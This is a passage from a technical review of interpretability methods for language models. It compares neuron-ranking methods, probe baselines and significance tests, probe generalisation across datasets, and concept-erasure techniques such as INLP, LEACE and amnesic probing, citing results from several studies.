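Antverg and Belinkov made this kind of comparison in 156 settings, each combining a language, a grammatical attribute such as tense or gender, and one of three layers. They used seven rankings, made up of three rankings, the reverse of each, and a random one. They trained a linear and a Gaussian classifier on up to 150 of the top neurons in each ranking.

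In almost half of the settings, every ranking in its normal order beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, with either classifier. In the other settings, one classifier given a random or reversed ranking beat the other classifier given its own ranking in the normal order. Someone who looked only at accuracy could therefore have preferred a list of the least informative neurons.

Sometimes the Gaussian classifier won in this way and sometimes the linear one did. The Gaussian classifier was less selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense, so part of its advantage probably came from memorising which label went with which word. This was the case in most of the part-of-speech settings, where memorising is especially useful. In other settings, few of the informative neurons had Gaussian activations, so the Gaussian classifier modelled them badly and was sometimes less accurate than always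 guessing the most common label.

Comparing rankings fairly requires using the same classifier for each. Across the settings, both classifiers did significantly better with each ranking in its normal order than with random neurons, and better with random neurons than with the reversed order, so all three methods find real information. With few neurons, even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but with more neurons its own ranking was better. Antverg and Belinkov give two possible reasons: the Gaussian method's greedy selection examines a shrinking share of the possible sets as the list grows, and it passes over informative neurons whose activations aren't Gaussian. The mean-difference ranking did reasonably well but was usually behind the other two.

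### Shifting and zeroing the selected neurons

The order changed when Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model used the neurons. They moved the top-ranked neurons of a word's activation from the average for its own value, $z$, toward the average for another value, $z'$:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,(\mu_{z'j}-\mu_{zj}).$$

The coefficient $\alpha_j$ was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to zero for the lowest-ranked one. A prediction counted as a success if it was another form of the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" instead of "makes" for tense.

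For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the mean-difference ranking produced the intended change in 37% of predictions, and another 12% were wrong in some other way. Setting the same neurons to zero produced no intended changes and made only 1% of predictions wrong.

Zeroing neurons was generally ineffective. In most settings, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons at layer 2 without increasing the error rate. When they zeroed 600 to 700, the model mostly predicted nonsensical punctuation. Zero isn't a neuron's typical value for either masculine or feminine words, so we shouldn't expect zeroing to turn one into the other. The remaining neurons may also carry enough information about gender to leave the model's predictions unchanged. A failed zeroing test is therefore weak evidence that the list of important neurons is wrong.

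The mean-difference ranking did best in the shifting test. Antverg and Belinkov report success rates at the point where adding neurons stopped helping much, for eight combinations of language and attribute at three layers. In multilingual BERT, the mean-difference ranking had the highest rate in 19 of these 24 cases and usually needed fewer neurons. In XLM-R, it had the highest rate in 11 cases and the linear ranking did in eight, with five ties. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best for small probes, generally came last in both models.

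They conclude that the mean difference tends to select neurons the model uses. But the test favours this ranking because it shifts each neuron in proportion to its mean difference. For any given number of neurons, the ranking therefore picks those that the intervention will move furthest. The mean-difference ranking also caused more errors of other kinds, as we would expect from a larger change. The linear ranking may have beaten the Gaussian one for the same reason, since its lists overlap more with those of the mean difference. Comparing the rankings at equal side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did for steering directions, would help to distinguish the effect of choosing good neurons from the effect of changing the activations more.

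### A vote among six methods

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, judged methods by how well they agreed with one another, because they had found accuracy to be a poor guide. A linear classifier using 30 selected BERT neurons detected parts of speech with 91% to 95% accuracy, but one using random neurons reached 81% with 30 neurons and 92% with 100. They also thought labeling the correct neurons by hand was impractical, because several different sets may represent the same concept.

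They compared the mean difference, greedy Gaussian selection and three rankings by the weights of logistic regression, with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both (the elastic net). The sixth method, here called the threshold method, scores a neuron by how closely the words on which it is highly active match the words that have the concept. For each method, Fan and colleagues calculated the average intersection over union with the other methods' lists. They also had the other methods vote on a consensus list, with more points for neurons they ranked higher, and measured its overlap with the method's own list. The table shows the results for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over three layers and lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons:

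| Method | Average overlap | Overlap with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 weights | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Threshold | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The chance formula gives about 0.02 for lists of these sizes, which matches the random row. Every method therefore agrees with the others more than chance predicts, but only partly. An intersection over union of 0.269 means two lists share roughly 40% of their neurons. Only the most similar pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, although Fan and colleagues state this of the methods in general in their summary. The overlap reached 66% between the mean difference and the elastic net, and 64% between the elastic net and L1. L2's overlap with any other method never exceeded 29%, and the Gaussian ranking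 didn't substantially agree with any of them.

Agreement also depended on the layer. In BERT, the elastic net's overlap with the consensus fell from 0.544 at layer 6 to 0.391 at layer 12, while the mean-difference method's overlap fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. In the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, L2 matched the consensus better than L1 or the elastic net did. Fan and colleagues suspect that neurons in these layers are highly correlated. If so, an L1 penalty could select among them somewhat arbitrarily.

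The main objection to voting is that methods can agree and still be wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" that outvotes the rest, and that a method that finds entirely different neurons would score poorly even if it were right. They hoped to reduce the problem by including many different methods, but three of the six in their comparison are logistic regressions that differ only in the penalty. Two of these, L1 and elastic net, use the same L1 strength, so each raises the other's score.

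A low score could also mean that a method measures something different from the other methods. In the earlier example with the redundant neuron A′, the mean difference and greedy selection each pick two neurons and agree on only one, although both work as intended. A vote favours neurons that are strong on their own and can overlook those that help only in combination with others.

Methods can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for coordinates with large values. Fan and colleagues tested a variant of the mean difference that partly corrects for this by dividing it by the neuron's range among words with the concept. At BERT's layer 6, the variant's overlap with the consensus was 0.476, compared with 0.550 for the ordinary mean difference, so scale explains little of the agreement there. In XLM-R's last layer, the overlaps were 0.253 and 0.497, so scale may matter more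 there. However, the consensus differed slightly between the two methods, because the ordinary mean difference was counted in the consensus for the variant but not in its own.

### Causal importance and activation size

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found that the method of selecting language neurons could change the conclusion about a model. They studied 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and looked for MLP neurons specific to Chinese or English. Their main ranking scored each neuron by the average of

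$$\left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\right|,$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the model's loss on the text. This estimates how much the loss would change if the neuron were zero. They then set the top neurons for each language to zero and measured the loss on new sentences in both languages.

Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Wu and colleagues then selected neurons in nine of the models by how much their activations differed between the languages. Removing these neurons harmed the matching language significantly more than the other in seven of the nine models for each language.

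Equal counts show only that Chinese lost its advantage, although Wu and colleagues describe the result as a reversal of the asymmetry. They tested each model on 12 sentences per language, so some of the non-significant results may be due to the small sample. They compared the effects of removing the neurons, not the lists themselves, so we don't know how many neurons the two rankings share.

Rankings by activation size and by estimated effect on the loss can disagree because a neuron may be very active on Chinese text while later layers hardly use it. Such a neuron ranks high by activation size but low by estimated effect. Comparing the rankings by zeroing neurons and measuring the change in loss favors the ranking by estimated effect, because that ranking estimates what the test measures.

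A selection rule can also determine what kind of neuron a researcher finds. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number from 1 to 40. Ranking by linear correlation found only neurons whose activation rises or falls steadily with the number. It missed those that peak in the middle of the range, because a neuron that peaks near 18, for example, has a low correlation. When they ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted, these mid-range neurons made up as much as 43% of the top 30, depending on the model. Several Qwen models had none in the top 30, but every model had some further down the ranking.

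### Random neurons that also work

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether a few neurons encode a sentence's grammaticality. "Neuron" here means any coordinate of any layer's output at the last token. They used six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to distinguish ordinary English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested the probes on sets of sentences with grammaticality labels.

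Wang and colleagues used an L1-penalised probe to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of the neurons, then trained a new L2-penalised probe on those alone. They also trained the same kind of probe on 30 random sets of each size. The selected neurons predicted grammaticality well even at 0.01%, or about 10 neurons. The random sets also predicted it, but less accurately, and the gap was widest for the smallest sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across most layers but that some neurons carry a disproportionate share.

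The selected neurons were most concentrated in the last layer, even though probes trained on whole layers did best in the middle of the network (at layer 11 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, for example). So the two approaches would locate grammaticality at different depths. One reason may be that a layer can have the best few neurons without having the most information overall. The scale of the activations might also contribute if they weren't standardised, because values in the residual stream usually grow with depth.

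Concepts can also be spread across SAE features. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained probes on SAE features from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most features were informative about only one concept, but a probe's performance generally kept improving until it used about 10 features.

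The best feature for detecting a concept may be a poor one for controlling it. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues increased the feature that correlated best with one concept, unrelated concepts often changed too.

### What a list of neurons can support

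Suppose a layer has 768 neurons with independent Gaussian noise, and half of the texts are French. In one version, every neuron's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher in French texts. In another, 10 neurons have a gap of 1.75 standard deviations and the rest have none. A linear probe on the whole layer is equally accurate in both cases, but smaller sets of neurons give different results:

| Neurons available to the probe | Signal in all 768 neurons | Signal in 10 neurons |
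|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Top 10 | 62% | 99.7% |
| Random 100 | 84% | 77% on average |
| All except the top 10 | 99.7% | 50% |

In the first version, any 100 neurons give 84% accuracy. Two researchers who rank the neurons on separate samples of text will get different lists, because only sampling noise distinguishes one neuron from another. Their top 100 lists will share about 13 neurons, the number expected by chance, and will work equally well. Neither researcher has made a mistake, since there is no distinct group of "French neurons" to find.

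The accuracy of random sets doesn't distinguish the two versions well. A random set of 100 neurons does fairly well even when only 10 carry the signal, because it usually includes at least one of the 10. The probe trained on everything except the top 10 distinguishes the versions much better, because its accuracy falls to chance when the signal is concentrated but doesn't drop when the signal is spread out. Real layers probably lie between these extremes, as the grammaticality results suggest, and correlated noise would change the exact figures.

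Held-out accuracy can support the claim that 50 particular neurons detect French. To claim that French is concentrated in those neurons, a researcher also needs to show that a probe on the remaining neurons does much worse. To call them *the* French neurons, the researcher should find mostly the same ones when repeating the selection on new texts and with a different method. These lists should also overlap more than lists for unrelated concepts do. If the lists keep changing while the accuracy stays the same, the evidence supports a claim about the layer, but not about individual neurons.

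## Checks on the data, the labels and the baseline

Even when several selection methods agree on a list of neurons, a flaw in the labelled texts could have biased all their results. Without changing the model, researchers can look for such flaws by examining the data, comparing the probe with simpler baselines and testing it on new texts.

### Choosing the negative examples

Gurnee and colleagues describe two datasets that wouldn't work for finding where a model represents politicians. If the negative examples are random words, hardly any of them refer to people, so a probe can succeed by detecting people in general. If the dataset contains only people's names, a probe can succeed by detecting political content, which phrases like "the Democratic Party" also have. A better dataset would include both people who aren't politicians and political phrases that don't name a politician.

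Precision and recall can then show whether a neuron's concept is too broad or too narrow. Suppose one test set has 100 politicians and 900 random words, and another replaces 200 of the random words with 100 other people and 100 political phrases. Four imaginary neurons would score as follows:

| The neuron fires on | Precision, random negatives | Precision, with near misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
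| Politicians | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All people | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| All political content | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Senators (30 of the 100 politicians) | 100% | 100% | 30% |

High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron represents something broader than the label, or that it also responds to unrelated things. Looking at the false positives helps to distinguish these two cases. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label. Both figures depend on the threshold, so checking several thresholds helps before drawing either conclusion.

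Averaging activations over a text can hide the fact that a neuron responds to only part of a concept. Nearly every French text contains nouns, so a neuron that fires only on French nouns could have high recall for whole texts but low recall for individual French words.

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) matched their positive and negative examples more closely. For each of four abstract concepts, including ambition, they had a language model write pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair were modelled on the same passage from a book, but only one contained the concept. In one pair, the first speaker aims to reach a million followers, while the other needs the followers to see something. Sentence structure is therefore unlikely to reveal the label, but individual words such as "aim" still can.

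### Concepts that occur together

Even with good negative examples, two concepts may be correlated in the data. If two yes-or-no concepts each occur in half of the texts and have a correlation of $\rho$, their labels agree in $(1+\rho)/2$ of the texts. A probe that detects only the wrong concept would therefore be 75% accurate at a correlation of 0.5 and 95% accurate at 0.9.

Mueller and colleagues used their generated sentences to test how correlations between concepts in the training data affect probes. They made two concepts, such as positive sentiment and the subject of science, more correlated by repeating sentences that had both, then measured how closely each probe's score followed the true label. The probes' performance was steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that, although they still did better than every kind of SAE up to 0.9. One kind of SAE, which learns from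 differences between the activations of paired sentences, performed steadily even at a correlation of 1.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the best method, researchers may not need to worry about correlated concepts unless the correlation is nearly complete. For ordinary probes, their results suggest that weaker correlations are also a concern. They also note that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, though a few examples where the concepts differ make it possible in theory. The experiment used simple sentences and didn't examine whether correlation changes the layer where a concept seems to be.

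A researcher can check whether a probe has learned the wrong one of two concepts by scoring it separately on texts where only one of them is present. If it has, it would get all of these texts wrong, even if its overall accuracy was 95%.

### What the input already reveals

A high probe score means less if a simple classifier can match it from the text alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for a text's authorship with four baselines. Three are logistic regressions, one on short sequences of characters, one on words and word pairs, and one on 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. The fourth is a probe on the average of the tokens' input embeddings, before any layer has processed them.

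Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applied text baselines to four well-known probing results. He calls the baseline's score the floor and the best score obtainable from the full input the ceiling, and measures the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R_{\text{probe}} - R_{\text{floor}}}{R_{\text{ceiling}} - R_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Comparisons with baselines supported some probe results more than others. In Othello, a linear probe for black, white and empty squares reached 74% accuracy, below the 80% of a baseline that used who placed each disc but ignored all flips. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, the probe reached 99% and the baseline 81%. Probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations scored 94% to 98%, but word-based classifiers scored 92% to 98%. Garg doesn't conclude that the model fails to represent these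 attributes, because the conversations had been written to reveal them and so can't be used to tell whether it does.

A text baseline has the same score at every layer, so subtracting it can't change which layer scores highest. But the baseline can show that most of a probe's score could be achieved using the text alone.

### Ambition in averaged embeddings

Abdelwahab and colleagues probed Llama 3 8B for whether short texts express ambition. A probe on the average of all the embeddings (layer 0) reached 87% accuracy. Probes on only the last token of each text reached about 50% at layer 0, 81% at layer 1 and 91% at layer 15. Taken alone, the last-token results would suggest that the model works out over many layers whether a text expresses ambition.

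Accuracy at layer 15 is about 41 percentage points higher than with the last token's own embedding, but only 4 points higher than with the averaged embeddings. Much of the rise could therefore come from attention moving information about individual words to the last token. On these texts, a high score in the middle layers is weak evidence that those layers form the concept of ambition. Shuffling the training labels wouldn't reveal this problem, because it also breaks the link between words and labels. When Abdelwahab and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected.

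They argue that averaging fails on longer texts, so the model's own computation is necessary there. They tested this on 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which only two sentences expressed ambition. At layer 13, the probe's output for the latest token rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it elsewhere. When they averaged the activations of all tokens up to that point, this pattern disappeared because averaging diluted the brief signal.

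However, both versions used activations from layer 13, so this comparison doesn't test the embeddings themselves. It also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the latest token mainly reflects the words of the current sentence. A fairer baseline would average the layer 0 embeddings of that sentence alone. If this baseline tracked ambition almost as well as layer 13 did, the stories would provide little evidence that middle layers form the concept either.

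### Comparing with an untrained network

Another baseline, which Hewitt and Liang also used, is an untrained network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish, turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher trains the same probe on $B$ random networks and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high}\}}{B+1}.$$

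The test compared trained BERT with 100 random versions of it. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the embeddings, and even random layers preserve it. Unlike a text baseline, this baseline varies with depth, so it can change which layers stand out.

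With 100 random networks, $p$ can't be lower than about 0.01. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a researcher who applies it to tests on 12 layers needs a $p$ of about 0.004 or lower. That takes at least 239 random networks.

Comparisons with a random network also depend on which weights are random. In a test on Pythia-160M, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* keeps the trained embeddings and randomises only the later blocks. Probes predicted the coordinates of named places with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of about 0.45 from the embeddings and 0.38 after the random blocks. The trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random blocks, but so would a trained layer that only preserved the embeddings' 0.45. To claim that a layer adds information about location, a researcher should also compare it with the embeddings.

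### Is one layer really better than another?

If a probe has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent examples, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 0.95 percentage points for 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples. The difference between two such probes on separate test sets would have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

Researchers usually test every layer on the same examples, so they can use a more sensitive paired test. McNemar's test uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If neither layer is better, each probe should be right on about half of them.

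Suppose the probes on two layers differ in accuracy by half a percentage point on 1,000 examples, or five examples. The smallest two-sided $p$-value an exact paired test can then give is 0.0625, when the better probe is right on five examples that the other gets wrong and the two agree on the rest. A half-point difference on a test set of this size therefore cannot be significant at the 5% level. On 10,000 examples, the same difference might come from 150 examples that only the better probe gets right and 100 that only the other gets right. The paired test then gives a $p$-value of about 0.002, whereas treating the two scores as independent would give about 0.24.

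These calculations assume independent examples. If 1,000 test sentences come from only 50 speeches, the true uncertainty may be much larger. *Represented but misread* holds out whole groups of texts from the same source, which also prevents a probe from benefiting from similar texts in its training data.

Choosing the best layer on the test set also inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe's true accuracy is 90% at every one. If the layers' errors on 1,000 test examples were independent, the highest of the 32 scores would average about 92%. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real inflation is usually smaller. The layer should be chosen on validation data and its score reported on a separate test set, as *How well do truth probes generalise?* did. The same applies to the penalty and the pooling rule.

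A separate test set corrects the score but doesn't show whether another sample would have favoured another layer. For that, a researcher can bootstrap the ranking:

1. Save each layer's prediction for every validation example.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size with replacement, using the same examples for every layer.
3. Calculate each layer's accuracy on this sample and rank the layers.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and record how often each layer comes first and how widely its rank varies.

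If layers 13, 14 and 15 rank first in 25%, 40% and 30% of the samples, reporting "layers 13 to 15" is more accurate than reporting "layer 14". If the examples come in groups, the researcher should draw whole groups. This procedure covers only uncertainty from the validation examples. To include uncertainty from the training data, the researcher should also resample the training texts and refit every probe. This takes more computing time, but the researcher can reuse the saved activations.

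### Does the ranking survive on new data?

A ranking can be stable on one dataset and still depend on its quirks. Testing on other datasets helps because accidental cues in the wording often don't carry over. Garg found that a text baseline trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger could identify the true ones with 97% to 99% accuracy. On Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes, also trained on the number statements, reached 97%.

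The layers that do well on familiar data may not do well on new data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. The table shows results for SAPLMA, the MLP-based detector, on questions with short answers. A score of 1 means that the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible, and 0 is chance:

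| Model and layer | Same dataset | Several other datasets | Different tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B, middle | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B, last | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.06 |

For Llama, probes on most layers performed similarly on the training distribution, but on new data those on early and late layers did much worse than those on middle layers. The same probe family can therefore produce a fairly flat profile across layers on one test set and a peak in the middle layers on another. The probability the model gave its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma, better than these probes whenever the test data differed from the training data.

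Despite the poor transfer, Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes still worked well when they trained and tested them on each dataset separately. The information was still present, but the relationship between activations and correctness had apparently changed. A researcher with a new dataset should therefore apply the old probe to test whether the same direction still works, and train a new one to test whether the concept is readable at that layer.

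Other studies also favour middle layers, with some variation. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, probes from the first ten or so of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers transferred poorly, while many from layer 13 onwards transferred well. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds that intermediate layers of vision transformers are more robust than final ones. Within a layer, the best component to probe was the neurons when the new data differed greatly, and the normalised input to the MLP when the data hardly differed. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), which probes for language learners' proficiency, which model had the best average score on new data changed irregularly from layer to layer.

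There is less evidence on whether the best probe family stays the same. Stacey and colleagues found that most architectures were about equally robust, but that linear probes could be substantially worse, depending on how they were trained. A simpler probe therefore won't necessarily transfer better. The pooling rule made little difference on the training distribution, where averaging the answer's tokens scored 0.58 and using only the last one scored 0.57. On different tasks, the scores were 0.25 and 0.09.

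The labels can matter as much as the probe. Stacey and colleagues labelled answers either with AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency with a reference answer, or with a language model judge. On long answers evaluated with AlignScore, a probe trained on AlignScore labels scored 0.39, while one trained on the judge's labels scored −0.08. The two labelling methods apparently defined different concepts of a correct answer, so a layer profile for one may not apply to the other.

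Some probes still work on new data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tests probes that detect when a model confuses which details in a prompt belong together. Without retraining, the probes still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed. When two of these changes were combined, the probes were still better in five of the six. These shifts are narrower than a change of task, which may explain the better result.

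A probe can also score lower on new data because the data contain less information. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for how much the studies' true effects varied. On new data with noisier studies, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.34. But the best possible $R^2$ also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so the probe reached about 85% of the best possible $R^2$ in both cases. The raw scores alone would have wrongly suggested that the model's representation was worse on the new data.

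## Tests by intervention on the model

Researchers test whether a model uses a concept that probes can detect by changing the model's activations while it runs and observing the output. Removing the concept from one place in the model tests whether it is necessary there, and inserting it tests whether it is sufficient to change the output.

Palit and colleagues show that a probe's score can depend on features that don't affect the model's next token. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed sparse features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the next token. The average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next token didn't change for any prompt. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed it for every prompt and hardly affected the score. The two effects were less separate for truthfulness, where removing the probe's features changed the next token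 for 25% of prompts. Some separation is expected, because Palit and colleagues chose the features for these effects. The model might also use the toxicity information later in its reply, which a test on one token would miss.

### Deleting one direction

The simplest removal test deletes the direction that a linear probe found. If $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

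$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

Ablating a probe's direction means removing the part of the model's activations that lies along it, so the probe gives every text the same score. Researchers often take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needs the concept, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the concept. Jiang tested this with a refit check, training a new probe on the edited activations. The experiment covered five small architectures and three tasks, with four training runs for each combination. After one deletion, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 runs. For parity in Mamba's last layer, for example, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after.

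Jiang explains this with a two-coordinate example. Let $y$ be +1 for French and −1 for other languages, and suppose a layer stores it twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses only the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second coordinate. If later layers depend on the first coordinate, the deletion makes the model fail even though $y$ can still be read from the layer. If they depend on the second, the deletion has no effect on the model even though it uses $y$.

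In the small models, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third on bracket depth but by at most 4.9% on parity, although probes could be refitted in both cases. An appendix reports larger losses on parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which are hard to reconcile with the main result. Jiang concludes that neither a large loss nor a small one shows whether the model needs the concept.

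Deleting random directions with similar variance reduced accuracy by at most 0.4% in relative terms, so a much larger drop after deleting the probe's direction is evidence that later layers depend on something along it, possibly one copy of the concept. The absence of a drop is much less informative, because the model may be using another copy.

A deletion can also have no effect because it barely changes the activations. This can happen with probes fitted to standardised activations, because standardising gives more influence to coordinates that hardly vary. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, fine-tuned on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting that direction worsened performance by 0.02%, which is very little evidence about whether the model uses parity.

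The choice of linear probe also affects what remains after a deletion. In the earlier example where neuron 2 only shares neuron 1's noise, deleting the LDA direction, $(1, -0.8)$, reduces the best linear probe's accuracy from 95% to 68%. Deleting the mean-difference direction reduces it to chance, even though the mean difference is the less accurate probe.

### Erasing all linear information

The mean difference works in this example because deleting it makes the two classes' averages equal. With equal averages, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction. If the loss $L$ is convex in the score, as the logistic loss is, then

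$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(w\cdot h+b,\,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_y\big[L(w\cdot\mu_y+b,\,y)\big],$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average activation for class $y$. When the averages are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every text the same score.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) instead deletes the weight vectors of successive probes:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
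2. Delete its direction.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the deleted directions, the result is $h' = h - UU^\top h$. In the example with $h = (y, y)$, two rounds are enough if each probe uses one coordinate. Real activations may need many more rounds. In Jiang's small models, which have 128 dimensions per layer, INLP often deleted 100 directions, its limit, and a probe could still beat chance. Deleting so many directions also removes information unrelated to the concept.

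Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give a formula that erases all linear information in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it appears as

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations, and $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ whitens them. The matrix $P$ projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations vary with the label. A concept with two values has at most one such direction, and if $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

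$$h' = h - \frac{w_{\text{LDA}}\cdot(h-\mu)}{w_{\text{LDA}}\cdot\Delta\mu}\;\Delta\mu.$$

LEACE therefore measures the concept with the LDA filter but subtracts it along the mean difference. In the two-neuron example, it replaces neuron 1's activation with $1 + 0.8h_2$, the best linear prediction from neuron 2, and leaves neuron 2 unchanged. The mean squared change is 1.36, compared with 2 for setting neuron 1 to its overall average, because LEACE keeps the noise that the neurons share. That noise might represent something useful, such as sentence length.

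*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states LEACE's condition for perfect linear erasure as zero covariance between the edited activations and the concept. Activations can meet this condition and still contain nonlinear information about the concept. In the earlier example, where French texts are those where two coordinates have the same sign, the class averages are already equal, so LEACE changes nothing and an MLP probe can still identify French perfectly.

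Some erasure methods can even add nonlinear information. *LEACE* includes an "oracle" version for cases where the researcher knows each text's label $z$:

$$h' = h - \Sigma_{hz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\big(z-\mathbb{E}[z]\big).$$

For two classes, this shifts each class's average to the overall average. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that because the edit depends on the label, it can make the concept easier to extract nonlinearly. Suppose half the texts are French, and a neuron is 1 in 60% of French texts and 40% of others, and 0 otherwise. The edit subtracts 0.1 in French texts and adds 0.1 in the others. French texts now have −0.1 or 0.9 and the others have 0.1 or 1.1, so a nonlinear probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 100%.

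After this edit, a simple threshold that labels only values below zero as French still gives 70% accuracy, even though logistic regression can do no better than a constant prediction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly points out that AUROC can differ from chance when the class averages are equal. A refit check should therefore report accuracy or AUROC as well as loss, and include a nonlinear probe. Passing with one nonlinear probe doesn't prove complete erasure. As Jiang notes, Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) found that erasure designed to block one kind of nonlinear probe didn't protect against another.

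### What erasure costs a model

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the activations just before the word-prediction layer. The input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

They used two controls. One deleted the same number of random directions, to measure the damage from losing dimensions. The other gave the erased labels back as extra inputs and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the labels could account for the damage. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each edit:

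| Erased property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | After erasure | After random deletion | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
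| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing the boundary information slightly improved the model's word prediction. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much erasing a property hurt word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property at that layer.

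The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, where erasure did far more damage than random deletion. It is weaker for grammatical dependency, where INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions and deleting random ones did almost as much damage. Giving the labels back also restored less of the accuracy, which suggests that the erasure had removed other information. This control can overstate recovery, because adding labels and retraining improved even the unedited model by 3 to 4 points.

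The results also depended on the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries slightly reduced accuracy instead of improving it. A claim that a model doesn't use a concept should therefore specify the task and the inputs.

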